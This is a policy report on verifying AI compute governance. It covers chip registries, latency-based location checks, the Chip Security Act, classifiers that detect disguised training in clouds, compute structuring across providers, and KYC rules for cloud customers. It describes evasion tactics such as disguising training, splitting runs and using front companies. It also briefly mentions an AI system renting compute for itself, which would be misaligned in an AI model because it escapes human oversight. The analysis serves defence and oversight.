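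A host government's help probably matters most for hiding the 40 MW site. The estimates for Colossus relied on published permits, information from the electricity company and a flight over Memphis. A government protecting a secret project could block all three. A 4 MW site is hard to find even without such protection, and a 400 MW site still needs cooling equipment and substations, which no government can hide from every foreign satellite. At 40 MW, foreign analysts without local records may be unable to tell the site from other large buildings.

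### Combining several kinds of evidence

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as supplements because they consider these less robust than other methods. Their main proposal is six "layers" of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips that record what the chips do, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three, which rely on people, are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. They intend each layer, once fully developed, to be able to verify an agreement alone, so that the others can serve as backups if it fails.

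The benefit of having several layers depends on how independent they are, and Baker and colleagues call them only "largely" independent. If each layer had, for illustration, a 30% chance of exposing a violation, six independent layers would together have an 88% chance (1 − 0.7^6), and three would have a 66% chance. But a government that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, so the combined chance would be lower.

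A sensor or an intercepting device measures only the machines it is attached to. To find an unknown site, inspectors therefore need informants, intelligence or an account of where all the chips went. Even weak evidence, such as a satellite image of an undeclared building with rows of cooling towers, can give inspectors a reason to ask for a visit and intelligence agencies a place to investigate. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that in nuclear non-proliferation a refusal may be treated as a sign of a more serious breach.

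Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes "unclear", while Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective. Both views are reasonable because the chance of exposure depends on how many people know the secret and how likely each is to report it. If each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, a project with 20 such people has an 18% chance of exposure and one with 200 has an 87% chance. If loyalty or fear reduces each person's chance to 0.1%, the project with 200 people has only an 18% chance. Builders and electricians who don't know what a site is for add little to the risk unless someone asks them the right questions.

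Baker and colleagues concede other gaps. Chip security features depend on suppliers that rival states may not trust, and owners might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough. Evidence from intelligence agencies is hard for third parties to check. The proposal also covers only projects that use thousands of chips, so a 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP barely qualifies and a run of 10^24 is too small.

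### Counting chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart, who wrote their report at the same institute as Rahman, think authorities should mainly track chips and their supply chain instead of "hoping to detect secret data centers". They argue that covert sites may be hard to find, that distributed training may let many small sites work as one, and that chips are easier to monitor because they pass through a narrow supply chain. Authorities would first establish where each chip is, by inspecting data centres or watching the factories, and then check that it stays there.

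A registry is the simplest way to organise chip tracking. The manufacturer would enter each chip's serial number and first buyer, and every later seller would record the new owner and location. Inspectors could then visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras. They could start immediately, without any new technology, but only in countries that let them in.

Inspectors could detect missing chips by checking a random sample. Suppose a company has registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 2,900 of them elsewhere, enough for the 10^25 FLOP run. If an inspector asks to see 102 chips, chosen at random by serial number, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.971^102, or 95%. The calculation assumes that the company can't bring chips back for the visit and that the inspector can tell genuine chips from replicas. The defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly put serial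 numbers on replicas. The registry would also need to record broken and scrapped chips, so that inspectors don't mistake them for smuggled ones.

The same method is much less efficient when applied to the whole world's chips. Inspectors would have to check more than 20,000 chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 2,900 missing among 20 million, roughly the number of H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. No sample could reveal chips that never entered the registry, such as Chinese-made chips if China did not take part.

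### How a delay limits distance

Location checks could replace some of the visits. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a private key, a secret number stored in its hardware, and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. No signal can travel faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of T milliseconds limits the chip's distance d to

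d ≤ 300 × T / 2 kilometres.

If an exporter declares that a chip is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, a server in nearby Singapore can test the claim by sending the chip a message and timing the signed reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The nearest part of China's Hainan island is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and the mainland is farther, so the chip can't be in either. Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of its full speed, so the likely limit is 1,000 kilometres. The time the chip takes to sign the message reduces the possible distance further.

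| Reply time | Greatest possible distance | Limit over optical fibre | What a server in Singapore can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 300 km | 200 km | The chip is in the region around Singapore |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | It is not in mainland China or Hainan |
| 40 ms | 6,000 km | 4,000 km | It could be in most of Asia |

A busy network or an indirect cable route can delay the reply from a nearby chip, so a slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away. It is only a reason to investigate further, whereas a fast reply can clear the chip of suspicion. Servers in several places would give more chances of a fast reply.

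These checks show only where the hardware is. A chip that a Chinese company rents in Johor through an intermediary would pass, because it is where the exporter said it would be. Location checks are therefore useful against smuggling but do not show who is using rented chips.

### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers proposed the Chip Security Act in May 2025, which would require exporters to use such methods. Its sponsor is Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, and its first supporters came from both parties. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), argues that better detection of smuggling could also make export controls more flexible, allowing larger and faster shipments to US partners.

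In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, supported the bill by saying that exporters need confidence that the chips won't reach China's armed forces.

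The committee's version would require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips but would let the Commerce Department choose which kind. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, lists inspections of facilities, statements by companies and location signals from the chips as options. The choice matters because a signed reply from the chip is much harder to fake than a company's own statement. Requiring only a statement would add little, since the court cases suggest that a front company will sign a false one.

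The committee also relaxed the deadlines. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the two versions. Rehman campaigns against the development of dangerous AI and has no legal training, but quotes the committee's text at length.

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | Within 180 days | Within one year |
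| Rule on reporting possible diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if appropriate | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

If the committee's version became law in December 2026, basic mechanisms might not become compulsory until the end of 2027, or stronger ones until the end of 2030. Rehman assumes that the chip industry lobbied for the delay. The bill would allow, but not require, Commerce to record the location and end user of every exported chip, which would amount to a registry. Rehman also objects that the text calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, because an owner who knew the date could prepare. Commerce could fix this by inspecting at short notice.

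The reporting rule may be the most useful part. Companies would have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still couldn't confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden destinations, so a smuggler couldn't avoid attention simply by leaving the chip offline. But if 1% of a million exported chips were offline because they were broken or in storage, officials would have 10,000 chips to account for, more than three times the number needed for a 100-day training run of 10^25 FLOP. A thousand offline chips sold to one customer would deserve more attention than the same number sold to hundreds of customers.

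The sponsor then tried to attach the proposal to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Huizenga proposed that Commerce start assessing possible mechanisms on the day the law took effect. In July, China condemned the plan to add this and two other chip measures to the bill, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Senator Tim Scott, the last senior lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, approved them on December 3, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

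The text of the defence bill that Shepardson and Freifeld describe came out five days later. Its chip-tracking provisions may differ from the committee's version. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, and the president had to sign it.

### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives told him in private that they could do the tracking. Foster admits that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's question about it, according to Newsroom America. Foster also has an interest in making the bill look practical. Still, the claim is plausible for a basic check, which needs only a signed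 message and a clock, though a check that a well-funded opponent can't defeat is much harder to make.

*Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that MIT Technology Review had also asked Nvidia about its Fleet Intelligence software in October. A voluntary version of such software would mostly help honest owners keep track of their chips, whatever it can measure. Smugglers would have no reason to install it, so officials would learn little from its absence unless the law made it compulsory.

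Tampering is the most serious technical problem. If someone extracted a chip's private key, another machine could answer in its place and the server would measure the distance to that machine. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security issue and think chips probably need better defences against tampering before anyone can rely on remote checks. Occasional inspections would help in the meantime, because an inspector can see whether the chip that supposedly answered is in the building. Defeating the hardware of thousands of chips is also much harder than writing a false address. That may be enough to stop ordinary smugglers, but probably not a state with its own chip engineers.

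Buyers may worry that a tracking feature would give hackers or the US government a way into their systems. Baker and colleagues take this risk seriously and urge particular caution with any verification tool that can also enforce the rules. One safeguard they give as an example is requiring several parties to approve the tool's use. A location check only requires the chip to sign a message, so nobody needs to be able to read the chip's data or switch it off. Foreign buyers would still want proof that the manufacturer had added nothing else, which is hard to provide for a complicated chip.

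How much privacy is lost depends on how much the authorities record. Scher and Thiergart note that a delay check may show only a chip's general location, and it collects nothing about the work the chip is doing. A registry of owners is more sensitive, because a leak would show competitors or foreign spies how much computing power each company had. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to large-scale computing, which would spare most small users, but Scher and Thiergart think distributed training may force a treaty to cover relatively small sites too.

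Chips already sold are the hardest to bring into a tracking system. Scher and Thiergart suggest adding a second processor beside an existing chip to report its location, and Baker and colleagues think owners could fit some monitoring devices to old hardware. Both require the owner's cooperation, so they would work for a known data centre but not for chips that have already disappeared. Untracked chips will make up a shrinking share of the world's total as manufacturers sell tracked ones, but their number will fall only as they wear out. A tracking requirement that starts in late 2027 would come too late for the chips that smugglers have already brought into China.

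## Research on recognising training inside a cloud

A chip's location does not show what it is computing, but if the chip is rented, the cloud provider is in the best position to find out. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed using providers as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. Providers would keep records on customers who use very large amounts of compute, check what kind of work those customers do, and cut off any who break the rules. Most of the research since then has been about whether a provider can do the checking without reading a customer's code or data.

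### What the provider already knows

Heim and colleagues drew on providers' privacy policies and six interviews with cloud companies. They found that providers already collect most of the useful measurements in order to send bills and keep the machines running.

| Record | Why the provider has it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Billing | The most operations the customer could have done |
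| Power use, traffic between servers | Maintenance | How hard the machines work, and which work together |
| Utilisation of each chip and its memory | Some providers use it to improve their service | A better estimate of the operations done |
| Code, data and model | Providers do not normally look | What the job is |

The provider can use the bill alone to calculate an upper limit on the customer's computation. In 100 days, 2,900 H100s could in theory do about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, though 10^25 is more realistic. The provider therefore knows that this customer could have reached the EU's threshold, but needs utilisation records to judge whether it did. Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate "compute accounting". It doesn't show whether the customer trained one large model, trained twenty small ones, or ran a model that answered questions from the public.

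To tell these apart, the provider needs workload classification, which means inferring from technical measurements whether a job is training, inference or something else. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier run to stand out because tens of thousands of chips would be steadily busy, exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. That description is now slightly out of date. Reinforcement learning involves generating attempts, which is a form of inference, so part of a modern training run may look like inference to the provider.

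### Experiments on real chips

The evidence available in 2024 came mainly from a supercomputer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published records of 3,430 jobs, each labelled with which of 26 neural networks it used. The records included seven measurements for each chip, among them power draw, temperature and memory use. Their best result came from a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees. It identified the right network 93% of the time from one minute of data in the middle of a job, but only 82% of the time from the first minute, probably because many jobs begin the same way, by loading data.

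*An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) summarised each whole job instead of a single minute and achieved more than 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues cited this figure as evidence that classification could work. But every labelled job was a training job, so the software learned to tell which network someone was training, not whether they were training. Weiss and colleagues also seem to have split their data by chip instead of by job, so data from one job could appear in both the learning data and the test, which would make the test easier.

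Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether training can be distinguished from other computing work. They ran 1,404 jobs, including training, inference, scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining, on nine models of Nvidia chip. Once a second they recorded nine readings from the chips' built-in telemetry. A random forest classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It missed about 1% of the training and wrongly flagged 3% of the other work. It also did well on chip models that were not in the data it learned from.

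Rahman and Tajdari then disguised training as other work, improved the classifier, and repeated this for five rounds. The classifier caught every disguise it had seen examples of. It did worst against new disguises by an evader who had studied an earlier version of it, catching between 43% and 87% of them. It caught at least 99.6% of disguises that used several chips at once, partly because traffic between chips provides extra clues. This is encouraging for detecting large runs, which need thousands of chips, but the largest test used only eight.

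The provider controls the underlying software, so a cloud customer can't easily falsify these readings. A company or government that runs its own data centre could, so an inspector there would want an independent measurement. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their classifier could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was the chip updating the model's weights, which never happens in inference.

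Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69%. If large runs slowed by the same percentages, one that needed 2,900 H100s would need 4,000 to 9,400 to finish in the same time. A classifier trained without examples of the disguise it was tested on still caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth 48 to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and an extra rule raised this to at least 98%.

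All these classifiers need examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded what permitted work looks like on a chip and flagged anything different. The method caught all 188 short bursts of training that Kimpson hid within inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, an inspector who watched 2,900 chips separately would get about 330 false alarms an hour, so the inspector would have to combine evidence from many chips. The recording must also contain only permitted work. Kimpson found that if it includes training, the check can miss hidden training without giving any sign that something is wrong.

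Measuring the power use of a whole site would avoid the need for a probe on every chip. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with false alarms for 1% of inference. Against the most effective disguise tested, it still detected training within a day in at least 87% of cases. In small training experiments, that disguise required 93 to 267% more compute for the same result. But other equipment with a similar rhythm can also trigger the detector, and nobody has yet tried it on the power supply of a real data centre.

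### How far the tests were from a frontier run

The largest test on real hardware is reported in *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025). The team, which includes engineers from Huawei Cloud, had a commercial purpose. They wanted to find out why training jobs were running slowly on a platform whose customers rent machines and keep the details of their jobs private. The software uses only data on which chips communicate with each other, when, and how much they send. It groups chips that exchange data, then merges groups that use exactly the same servers, because traffic inside a server isn't visible at the network switches. From one minute of traffic, it correctly identified 19 training jobs on 2,880 chips.

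Jiang and colleagues have used the system in daily operation since October 2024, so a provider can map large jobs without looking inside them. But they already knew that the platform's customers were training models. They didn't test whether the system could distinguish training from large-scale inference, and nobody was trying to disguise their jobs.

| Study | What it measured | Largest test | Result |
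|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Seven sensors per chip | 3,430 jobs on a cluster of 448 older chips | 93% accuracy in naming the network |
| Weiss and colleagues | The same data | The same jobs | Over 95% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Network traffic | 2,880 chips | Found all 19 training jobs |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings per chip | 8 chips | 98.2% accuracy in recognising training |
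| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in power cables | 1 chip | 97% accuracy across three kinds of work |
| Kimpson | Current, compared with permitted work | 1 chip | Caught all 188 hidden bursts |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole site | Simulation | At least 96% of undisguised training |

A 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 290,000 H100s, a hundred times as many chips as the largest of these tests used. The experiments with disguises were much smaller. Rahman and Tajdari's jobs used 117 chip-hours in total, while a single run of 10^25 FLOP takes 6.9 million. Gargiulo and Kulp's models had 4 to 21 billion parameters, and Kimpson's had 168 million. The physical difference between training and inference should persist at larger scales, but the software and the mix of jobs will be more varied in a commercial cloud than in a laboratory.

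Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, 20 of which are undeclared training. If Rahman and Tajdari's error rates held for whole jobs, the provider would catch nearly all 20 and wrongly flag about 30 others. That is accurate enough to justify questioning a flagged customer, but not closing the account. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed both private classification and resistance to deliberate deception as unsolved. The newer experiments show progress on resisting deception, but only at small scale.

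### Adding up the jobs

Even a perfect classifier would miss a large run if it looked at each job separately and the customer had divided the run into pieces. This is a form of compute structuring, which means splitting or altering jobs so that none triggers a rule that applies to the whole. The term comes from banking, where criminals break up large payments to stay below reporting limits. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to put the pieces back together. (Fist also worked on Heim's proposal.)

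Their method first compares each job with three limits: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between servers. A job counts as training if it exceeds all three or if the customer declares it to be training. Otherwise, it counts as potential training if it exceeds one or two limits, and as non-training if it is below all three, so the method ignores small runs by design. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the limit on total operations at 10^24, low enough to flag a piece that is a hundredth of the whole.

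The provider then adds up a customer's marked jobs that ran one after another. It also adds jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged more than a set amount of data, since parts of one training run normally have to share results. If the combined operations or combined speed exceeds a second set of limits, someone inspects the customer's work.

Suppose a customer trains a model in three stages of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, each starting from the previous stage's weights. Each stage takes 11,600 H100s and 100 days, and the three together cost about $230–290 million at October's rental prices. No stage reaches California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but each is 40 times the method's lower limit, so the provider marks all three. The total is 8 × 10^25 FLOP after two stages, and the third takes it over the threshold, to 1.2 × 10^26. Because the method also counts jobs that a customer has booked, the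 provider could raise the alarm before the third stage begins.

The speed limit could raise an alarm much earlier. Seferis and Fist want it low enough that a frontier model would take at least three or four years to train without exceeding it. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the limit would be about 10^18 operations a second, or 2,000 to 2,600 H100s. The customer in the example would exceed this on the first day. So would every other customer with that many busy chips and a job the provider had marked, including many who never intend to do a large run.

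Adding up jobs correctly can also produce a false alarm. A company that trained three unrelated models with 4 × 10^25 FLOP each would have the same total as the customer in the example, but none of its models would have crossed a threshold on its own. An inspector would need to establish whether the later jobs continued the earlier ones, which the totals can't show.

Disguise is less of a problem for this method than for the classifiers, because a customer can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the operations that training requires. Rahman and Tajdari argue that the defence against structuring fails if customers can disguise training as other work. That seems too strong, since a large enough job would still exceed the limit on total operations. But the provider would then have a long list of large jobs and would need a good classifier to remove the ones that aren't training.

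Seferis and Fist concede that detection is weak when parallel jobs exchange very little data. They thought training this way was unlikely to work for frontier models because the experiments they knew of involved models of at most a billion parameters. Covenant-72B has since shown that it can work for a much larger model, although that run used only about 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues more broadly that training thresholds are effective only while advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous.

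Seferis and Fist have not tried their method on any provider's records, so their work gives no evidence of how many real runs the method would catch or how many innocent customers it would flag. They provide algorithms, list ways to split or disguise a run, and argue that each way would trigger one of the checks, but they leave several of the limits for others to choose.

### When the jobs are at different providers

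The sum in the example depends on one company having all three records. If the customer runs each stage at a different provider, no provider sees more than 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A provider might still inspect its stage because of the speed limit, but it would find a job below the legal threshold.

| Arrangement | Largest total that anyone can link to one customer | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| One provider, one account | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
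| Three providers that share no reports | 4 × 10^25 | No |
| Three that share reports, under unconnected names | 4 × 10^25 | No |
| Three that share reports and know the common owner | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

Sharing reports is therefore not enough, because a central office could receive all three and still see three ordinary customers. Even a single provider can have this problem if a customer opens several accounts, as Parks allegedly did.

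Heim and colleagues think that splitting a run among providers would be hard in practice, because each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above today's models, a developer training the next generation would need more than ten providers to keep every piece below it. This is a good argument about frontier runs, since a run of 10^27 FLOP would need more than ten pieces to stay below 10^26. But the 1.2 × 10^26 run in the example needs only two, so runs slightly above a threshold would be much easier to split.

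### Whether the assumptions hold

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training. This may be about right for a single run of 10^27 FLOP, since five US companies own over 70% of the world's AI chips, but it is much less plausible for the pieces of a smaller run. Even Datasection, a newcomer, has the equivalent of about three times the 11,600 H100s in the example. Even more companies offer smaller rentals. The price survey used earlier covered 36 advertised H100 prices, though some may have come from the same company. The chips outside the five largest owners amount to about 6 million H100e, which would be enough for 500 clusters of 11,600 if they were divided equally.

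The number of providers matters for enforcement, although Seferis and Fist say the exact number is unimportant. Every additional provider has to join the reporting system, and a customer needs only a few that haven't joined to avoid it. Heim and colleagues expect oversight in one country to push some customers towards countries with less of it. They suggest making access to advanced chips conditional on joining, which would give governments a reason to cooperate but might also encourage them to buy chips elsewhere.

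The method also depends on providers knowing who their customers are. Providers already collect names, payment details and internet addresses, but Heim and colleagues acknowledge that customers can falsify much of this. Front companies have allegedly misled chip sellers with false paperwork, and a cloud provider that accepted such paperwork would count jobs under the wrong customer.

Shared reporting is only partly in place, and Seferis and Fist consider it mainly a political problem. Cloud companies compete with each other, so exchanging details of their largest customers could raise antitrust and commercial concerns. They could report to a central regulator instead, but customers abroad might not want a foreign government to have the reports.

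Seferis and Fist accept more false alarms to miss fewer training runs. They think this is tolerable because few companies can finance a frontier model. However, their suggested lower limit of 10^24 FLOP would cover any job that used 290 H100s for 100 days, which costs only $2–2.5 million. King's upper estimate of the capacity available to rent, 9 million H100e, could support about 31,000 jobs of that size at once. Most would never total anywhere near 10^26 FLOP, but the provider would have to track all of them, including large inference services. A higher limit would reduce this work but make it easier to hide a training run by splitting it into small jobs.

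None of this helps much if the developer owns the cloud. Heim and colleagues point out that the developer and the provider are then effectively the same company and may have a reason to collude. They suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections for such cases. A state that trains models in its own data centres poses the same problem, and an independent power measurement would be more useful there than the operator's records.

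### Confidentiality

These measurements can reveal details that customers keep private. Jiang and colleagues, for example, worked out from network traffic how customers had divided their models among chips. They also reconstructed the timing of one large job to within 0.3%. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical measurements to recover the design and even the weights of neural networks. An inspector's probe for detecting training could therefore also collect trade secrets, unless something limits what it records.

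The simplest protection is to record less. For compute accounting, a provider needs only the number of chips, the hours they ran and perhaps their average utilisation. It can reserve detailed measurements for the few very large jobs and delete the measurements once it has classified each job. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needs no access to code, training data or weights, although its readings still show how intensively a customer uses the chips.

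A regulator may want to know more, such as whether a developer used a particular training dataset. Heim and colleagues suggest "confidential computing", in which a protected part of the chip confirms a fact about a job without revealing the rest. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested it for this purpose. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) says existing tools of this kind can verify where a job came from and that it is isolated from other customers' work, but not how it uses the chips.

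Another design would record all the data entering and leaving a cluster without letting the inspector read it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that stores only a time and a hash for each piece of traffic. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, which changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal it. If an inspector later had doubts, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the stored hashes. The design is still schematic, and the operator would have to disclose something whenever the inspector asked for proof.

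Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with identifiers in reports shared among providers. A leaked report would then reveal less, but each customer's total across providers would be correct only if every provider used the same identifier for that customer. Someone would still have to find out who was behind each account before assigning an identifier.

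## Identity checks for cloud customers: the proposed rules and field tests of similar checks

A cloud provider can add up a customer's jobs only if it knows which accounts belong to that customer. Most proposals for cloud providers borrow from the know-your-customer (KYC) rules that have for decades required banks to work out who is behind an account. The US government proposed such rules for cloud providers in January 2024 but does not appear to have finalized them.

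### What a check involves

Suppose a new company asks a cloud provider for 2,900 H100s for 100 days. That is enough for a training run of 10^25 FLOP and would cost about $19–25 million at October's prices. A provider required to run KYC checks would first compare the company's certificate of incorporation, registered address and list of directors with a government register.

It would then look for the beneficial owner. Egan and Heim use the US banking definition, which covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or owns at least 25% of it. The control test includes people who run a company without owning much of it or holding a title there.

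The provider would also ask whose account the money comes from. If the payer has no obvious connection to the order, as with the shipping companies in the Earthmade case, the provider has good reason to ask more questions.

Intended use is harder to check, but the provider can compare the customer's explanation with the order. A company that only wants to run a small chatbot does not need 2,900 closely linked chips. Egan and Heim suggest relying on details the customer has to specify anyway, such as the type of cluster, how its chips are connected and the hours of use.

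Ownership and use can change after the contract starts, so the provider has to repeat parts of the check. The provider would report some customers to the government, such as those on a sanctions list or those that can't explain their funding. Even if a customer passes the check with false papers, investigators still have copies of the documents and a record of the payments.

### Egan and Heim's proposal

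In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed requiring the full check only above a compute threshold, which they suggested setting at the amount used to train models such as GPT-4. They argued that checking every AI customer would give officials more information than they could use and burden companies that pose little risk. Customers who spend tens of millions of dollars can afford the paperwork. Providers can also apply a threshold using only their billing records.

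A provider may not know in advance how much computing power a customer will use. Egan and Heim think this seldom matters for large runs, because a customer that wants thousands of scarce chips usually has to negotiate with sales staff, who may already check whether the customer can pay. For other cases, they propose warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the company in the example would trigger the warnings on days 50 and 80. If it had not passed the identity check by day 100, the provider would cut it off.

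Egan and Heim advised against a general ban on Chinese customers, which they expected to take business from US cloud companies and push China to develop its own supply. They would instead require a licence when companies on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, want more computing power than the threshold amount. For everyone else, the government would use the check mainly to learn who was doing large training runs. They added that verifying that customers are real legal entities could also stop an AI system from renting computing power for itself.

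According to Egan and Heim, few banks complied with US reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reporting rose sharply, though customers also tried harder to avoid being reported. The proposal for cloud providers therefore includes fines and possible rewards for whistleblowers. Officials could also investigate some customers directly, which is practical only because so few would be above the threshold.

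### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would require US cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and foreign beneficial owner before opening an account, even for a free trial. This would apply regardless of how much computing power the customer used. Providers would record names, addresses, contact details, the source of payment and the IP addresses from which the customer connected. They would keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

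Each provider would need a written programme explaining what it did when it couldn't verify a customer, such as refusing or restricting the account. Every year it would certify the programme to Commerce and report how many foreign customers remained unverified and how it was stopping customers who failed verification from opening new accounts. The last requirement is sensible, since Parks allegedly kept opening new accounts. But the rule would not have applied to Parks, an American, because it is meant to stop foreign cyberattacks and exempts accounts whose customer and beneficial owners are all US persons.

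The rule also covers foreign resellers. A US provider would have to make sure that each reseller ran its own identity checks, and would have to certify the reseller's programme to Commerce every year. If Commerce asked for the written programme, the provider would have ten days to supply it. If the provider knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

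These certifications describe a reseller's procedures and do not list its customers. If a Chinese developer rented US cloud capacity through a reseller in Malaysia, the developer's name would normally stay in the reseller's files until someone asked for it, though US officials would at least know which reseller to ask.

Large training runs are an exception. A provider would have 15 days to tell Commerce about a transaction that could let a foreign person train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The deadline would be 30 days for a reseller's customer. The report would include the identity of the ultimate beneficial owner, the expected number of operations, the run's start and end dates, the chip model and the measures protecting the model's weights. If a 100-day run began on the day of the transaction, officials would learn of it with at least 70 days left.

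The duty to report depends on the provider's "knowledge". The proposal takes this term from export law, where it includes being aware that something is highly probable, and where officials can infer it if a company deliberately avoids learning the facts. A provider therefore couldn't protect itself by not asking questions, but it probably wouldn't have broken the rule if it asked and the customer lied convincingly.

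Commerce could also restrict accounts held by particular foreign persons, or from particular countries, if they used US clouds for cyberattacks. This power would be too slow to stop a training run, because no provider would have to act until 180 days after the decision. But the fines could be large. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction, which would be $40 million for a $20 million rental.

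### Where the proposed rule stands

The proposal was meant to carry out two executive orders. Executive Order 13984, which Donald Trump signed in January 2021, required Commerce to make cloud providers verify their foreign customers. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 added the duties for foreign resellers and the reports on training runs. The revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 did not cancel the 2021 order, so Commerce could still finish the rule on basic identity checks.

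AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and the Commerce Department does not appear to have published a final version. Members of Congress have kept proposing similar requirements, which would be largely unnecessary if the rule were in force.

In May 2025 BIS issued narrower guidance, warning that exporters may need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if they know that the provider will use them to train models for Chinese companies and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. US persons who knowingly support such training may also need a licence. The guidance gives companies a reason to ask what a customer is doing, but it does not cover ordinary commercial models.

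### Bills in Congress

In January 2026, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, introduced a bill that would revive part of the Commerce proposal. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give Commerce 180 days to write rules requiring US cloud providers to verify their foreign customers. Providers would also have to inform intelligence agencies and the US cybersecurity agency when a customer had links to a "specified foreign entity", a term from tax law that includes companies controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

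The bill's heading refers to training AI models, but Commerce would have to exclude a customer only if it found the customer was using the cloud for malicious cyber activity. If a Chinese company openly trained an ordinary chatbot, the provider would report the company and could keep it as a customer. The bill sets no compute threshold and does not mention beneficial owners or resellers, so its effect on front companies would depend on the rules Commerce wrote. The bill would also require annual reports to Congress on the share of cloud customers that are specified foreign entities, a figure nobody has published so far.

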